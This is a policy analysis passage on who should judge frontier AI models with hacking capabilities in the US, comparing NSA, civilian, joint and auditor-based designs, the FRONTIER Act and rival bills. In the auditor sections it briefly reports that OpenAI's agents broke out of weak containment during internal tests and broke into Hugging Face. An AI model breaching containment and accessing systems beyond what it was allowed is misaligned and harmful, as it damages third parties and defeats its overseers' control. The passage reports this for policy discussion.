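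These four cases probably make security oversight look easier to correct than it is, because people tend to write histories of arrangements that caused a dispute and then changed. Other arrangements have lasted with little attention. For example, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the Patent Office order that a private inventor's application be kept secret at a defence agency's request, and more than 5,000 such orders have been in force in recent years.

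## Ways to combine security expertise with civilian accountability

If the president moved the decision on covered models to a civilian agency, the people who know most about foreign hackers would still work for the NSA. A reform therefore has to settle how civilians get that knowledge and what they may do when they disagree with the NSA. There are four main designs. A security agency can decide, as the NSA's director does now. A civilian agency can decide after hearing classified advice. Two agencies can share the decision, so that neither can designate a model alone. A civilian regulator can oversee accredited private auditors who check developers.

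### One disputed model under each design

Heron 3, the fictional model from the example of an unclassified summary, can illustrate how the designs differ. In this example, the benchmark gives a model ten attempts to take over a practice network, and the model is covered if it succeeds at least five times. Heron 3 succeeds six times, but in three of those it gets in through a security hole that the testers carelessly left in a server and that real companies close. Without those three successes, it would fall below the threshold. Heron Labs suspects a mistake and disputes the finding.

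Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides on the designation. Heron's cleared staff can find the bad server only if the agency shows them the record of each attempt. The company can ask the director to reconsider or complain to the White House, but neither has to answer, and the public learns nothing. The mistake may do Heron little harm, because the company can lawfully ignore the designation. The lack of an appeal would matter far more if Congress made the review compulsory.

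If a civilian agency made the decision, the NSA would supply the practice network and a classified opinion, much as security agencies advise the telecom regulator. CAISI staff with security clearances could read the logs, notice the server and ask for a new test. They would need enough expertise to question the NSA's judgment, and NIST often lacked that expertise when it worked with the NSA on encryption. CAISI could then publish its decision with the secret parts removed. Under an executive order, Heron's appeal would probably go no higher than the commerce secretary. A statute could let Heron appeal to a federal court, where a judge could read the classified logs in private.

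If the NSA and CAISI had to agree, CAISI could refuse to sign until the NSA repeated the test. A lasting disagreement would go to the president or his staff, because nobody else outranks both agencies. Heron could take part only if the rules allowed it, and the public might learn only the result.

When two agencies must sign, the rule for settling disagreements also strongly affects which mistakes are likely. Suppose each agency wrongly flags 10% of harmless models and misses 20% of dangerous ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both must agree to flag a model, they wrongly flag 1% of harmless models (0.1 × 0.1) but miss 36% of dangerous ones (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). If either agency's finding is enough, they wrongly flag 19% of harmless models and miss 4% of dangerous ones. These figures don't hold if CAISI only reads the NSA's results, because both agencies would then make the same mistake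 about the server.

Under the last design, Heron would pay an accredited auditor, who would test the model on a different network and report to Heron and the regulator. The public would get a redacted report. The regulator would decide what action to take, and its decision could be appealed to a court. The auditor could not use the NSA's network without a clearance, so the two scores might differ even if neither tester made a mistake.

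| | Security agency decides | Civilian agency decides on classified advice | Two agencies must agree | Accredited auditors under a civilian regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to secrets | Full | Whatever the security agency shares | Full for one of the two | Little without clearances |
| Speed | Fast | Slower, since staff must check the advice | Slowest, with a risk of deadlock | Regular checks, but slow action on a single model |
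| Public reasons | None required | Possible for most of a decision | Only what both will release | Redacted reports |
| Protection from political orders | Weak | Weak without a statute | Slightly better, though both answer to the president | Better for findings, since the president cannot dismiss the auditors |
| Burden on small firms | Clearances and secure storage | Similar | Two sets of questions | Fees, unless small firms are exempt |

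Having civilians decide with classified advice looks like the best of these options for measuring hacking skill. It still uses the NSA's knowledge, and it lets a civilian demand a second test and explain the outcome. But CAISI would need more money and more cleared staff. A reserve corps of experts who already hold clearances, which Rosen and O'Brien recommend for emergencies, could provide that staff quickly.

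Auditors are better suited to checking whether a company does what it has promised. During OpenAI's own tests, its agents broke into Hugging Face. An auditor might have noticed that the containment was weak, while a label for dangerous capabilities would not have contained the agents. A government could therefore use auditors alongside any of the other designs.

### What the president could change alone

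The president can change anything that concerns only how agencies behave. He could amend the order to specify who sets the threshold and who applies it, or to give CAISI the decision or a veto. He could also require the NSA to give developers written reasons and to have different staff repeat a disputed test. Publishing the framework and unclassified summaries would not require an amendment.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes changes of this kind. The Defense Department would choose the "third-party assessors" from the federally funded research and development centres, organisations such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory that do long-term research for a particular agency. There are 42 of these centres, sponsored by 12 agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA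 on the criteria for trusted partners. These criteria would be "function-based", so a hospital network or a power company could see what it had to do to qualify.

The centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on fees from AI developers. But the Defense Department sponsors all four centres the federation names, and the NSA itself sponsors one of them, at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Such a centre could easily catch a carelessly configured server, but it might find it harder to tell its sponsor that the whole method was wrong. The federation published the proposal on October 9, and by early December there was no sign that the White House would adopt it.

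Compelling companies, funding CAISI and giving developers a right to sue would all require a statute. Even by statute, Congress would struggle to stop the president from firing the official who makes the decisions. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not shield the single director of a powerful regulator from dismissal. Congress could more safely protect the decisions themselves by requiring evidence, published reasons and review by a judge.

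### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed attempt to combine security expertise with civilian accountability is the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June. CAISI exists only by a commerce secretary's decision, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that the draft would have written it into law. CAISI's director would also have licensed the private verifiers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

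The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte introduced in July, does not mention CAISI. The bill would put a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint, in charge of licensing. It would therefore create a civilian regulator but leave CAISI, the government's existing testing centre, without a statutory basis.

The duties grow with a company's size. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell Commerce about serious incidents within 72 hours. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a public safety framework and an annual audit of whether they follow it. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would need a licensed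 verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether the framework is good enough.

These thresholds spare small firms most of the cost. But a company needs an auditor only if it meets both, so a laboratory that had spent $8 billion and had nothing on sale would not need one.

A developer would not have to make the changes a verifier recommends. It would have 14 days to say what it would do about them, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. The bill would fine developers up to $1 million a day for refusing access or skipping reports, but not for replying on time and changing nothing. Commerce could probably close that gap by regulation.

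#### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The secretary could not suspend a model only because it crossed the NSA's cyber threshold.

If the secretary suspended Heron 3, the company would get a much better hearing than it can now. It could ask for one within ten days of a provisional order, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. He would have to prove that his evidence was adequate and show Heron everything he had relied on, so the company could find the bad server. If he then issued a final order, he would have to publish it, with redactions, and a federal court in Washington could set it aside as arbitrary. The order would expire after 90 days unless he made a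 new finding. Congress would receive every order within three days.

The hearing rule has no exception for classified evidence. If the secretary relied on an NSA assessment, he would apparently have to show it to the developer, so the NSA might prefer not to provide one. The bill also does not require him to consult a security agency. It protects developers well, but Congress would have to add a way for cleared lawyers or a judge to examine classified evidence.

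Judicial review would also come late. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order, which can last 45 days. The government's suspension of Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar order could begin and end before any court had considered the evidence.

The bill does more to limit political orders. Its emergency procedure would be the "exclusive means" by which any official, "including the President", could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block a restriction that bypassed this procedure. But officials could still cite a different reason for restricting a model. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic cited military intelligence users, and the department could argue that the bill did not cover such a letter. The emergency power would also belong to a member of the president's cabinet, who could act without the under secretary's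 agreement.

### Rival proposals

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge that there were three serious frontier AI bills by December: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Schiff's bill goes furthest, requiring developers to get approval before every release of an advanced model.

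The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer to having a civilian agency make decisions with advice from security agencies. Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems that companies offer to others. It might therefore not cover a repeat of the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

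Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let only a federal judge halt a model, at Commerce's request, and bar every other agency from doing so, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary acts before a court is involved. Anthropic has an obvious interest in requiring a judge's order first, having lost two models to a Commerce letter in June. But judges can issue temporary orders within a day when necessary, so this requirement need not cause long delays. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

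Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would make NSA review compulsory, and his July policy framework also proposed a testing process under NIST, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Warner may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee from January.

### Existing models in the states and Europe

States have gone further than Congress on outside audits. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires annual outside audits of major developers' safety practices, and Governor JB Pritzker said he would sign it. Earlier laws in California and New York relied on disclosure by the companies, according to Developments Today's *Illinois moves toward mandatory outside audits for frontier AI labs*.

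California's legislature has taken up two bills on who is fit to audit AI, though neither gives auditors access to federal secrets. SB 813, which it passed this year, requires a state agency to certify independent verification organisations by January 1, 2028, so that auditors' competence is tested in advance. AB 1405, a lighter bill from 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with the state and let anyone report their misconduct, which mainly makes bad auditors easier to find afterwards.

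The European Union has a civilian regulator with much stronger powers. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and companies can challenge them in the EU's courts.

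If Heron 3 were on sale in Europe, the AI Office could therefore act on its own tests, and Heron Labs could challenge that action in court. But intelligence services belong to the member states, so the office would depend on national governments to tell it what attackers can already do. It has also had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short to judge how well it uses them.

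### Whether a statute would date too quickly

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act say it can keep up with AI models, which change faster than Congress legislates, because it leaves the testing methods out of the statute. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, argues that licensed verifiers can change their methods as the technology changes. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, adds that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed.

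That works well for methods but not for the bill's coverage. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation but could not lower it. If developers learned to build an equally skilled hacking model with a tenth of the computation, it would fall outside the law until Congress acted. The EU's threshold for models with systemic risk is ten times lower, at 10^25, and the Commission can adjust it in either direction. Congress could give the under secretary the same power by adding a sentence to the bill.

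### Whether developers would capture their auditors

An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to keep the client happy. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting, and it approved accounts that were badly misleading. The FRONTIER Act would forbid developers to tie an auditor's pay to the result of the annual audit, and would bar either side from having a financial interest in the other. But the developer would still choose the auditor and could choose a different one the following year.

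Outside investigators can depend on the company they are investigating even when no one acts in bad faith. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of computing credits in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI, the company under investigation, provided the credits free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR also used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. Outside investigators may have few alternatives, because the developers control the best tools.

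Changing how auditors are assigned and paid can fix some of these problems. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists randomly assigned pollution auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. A pollution reading is easier to recheck than a judgement about catastrophic risk, but regulators could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way. The FRONTIER Act already requires large developers to pay a registration fee, which Congress could extend to cover audits.

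The bill does punish lax verifiers to some extent. Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier had approved failed to keep risks acceptably low, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored it. But the bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious injuries that they caused by wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier could lose its licence but would not have to compensate the victims.

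Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, also objects that oversight begins too late because the bill does not require companies to keep records as events happen. Without such a requirement, an auditor who comes once a year can check only what the company has chosen to write down.

Congress could fund CAISI to do the audits itself instead of relying on paid auditors. The main argument against this, made in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, is that the necessary tests do not exist yet. Competing auditors might develop them faster than a single office. But they might also compete to be the least demanding, unless the regulator has staff who can distinguish rigorous audits from lax ones. Private auditing therefore also requires a capable CAISI.

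### The Congress that sits from January 2027

All these bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first, and their sponsors disagree about state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own audit and reporting duties on developers, which would undercut laws in Illinois and California. On November 19, Trahan outlined a revision that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the revision and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

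Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans to override a veto. Trump favours "self-policing" by the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), so any bill to limit his powers would need a veto-proof majority.

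Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that veto-proof majorities may exist for narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection, incident reports to Congress and kill switches. Incident reports would give Congress some independent knowledge of what goes wrong, but they would not settle who judges a model like Heron 3 or give its developer a way to appeal.
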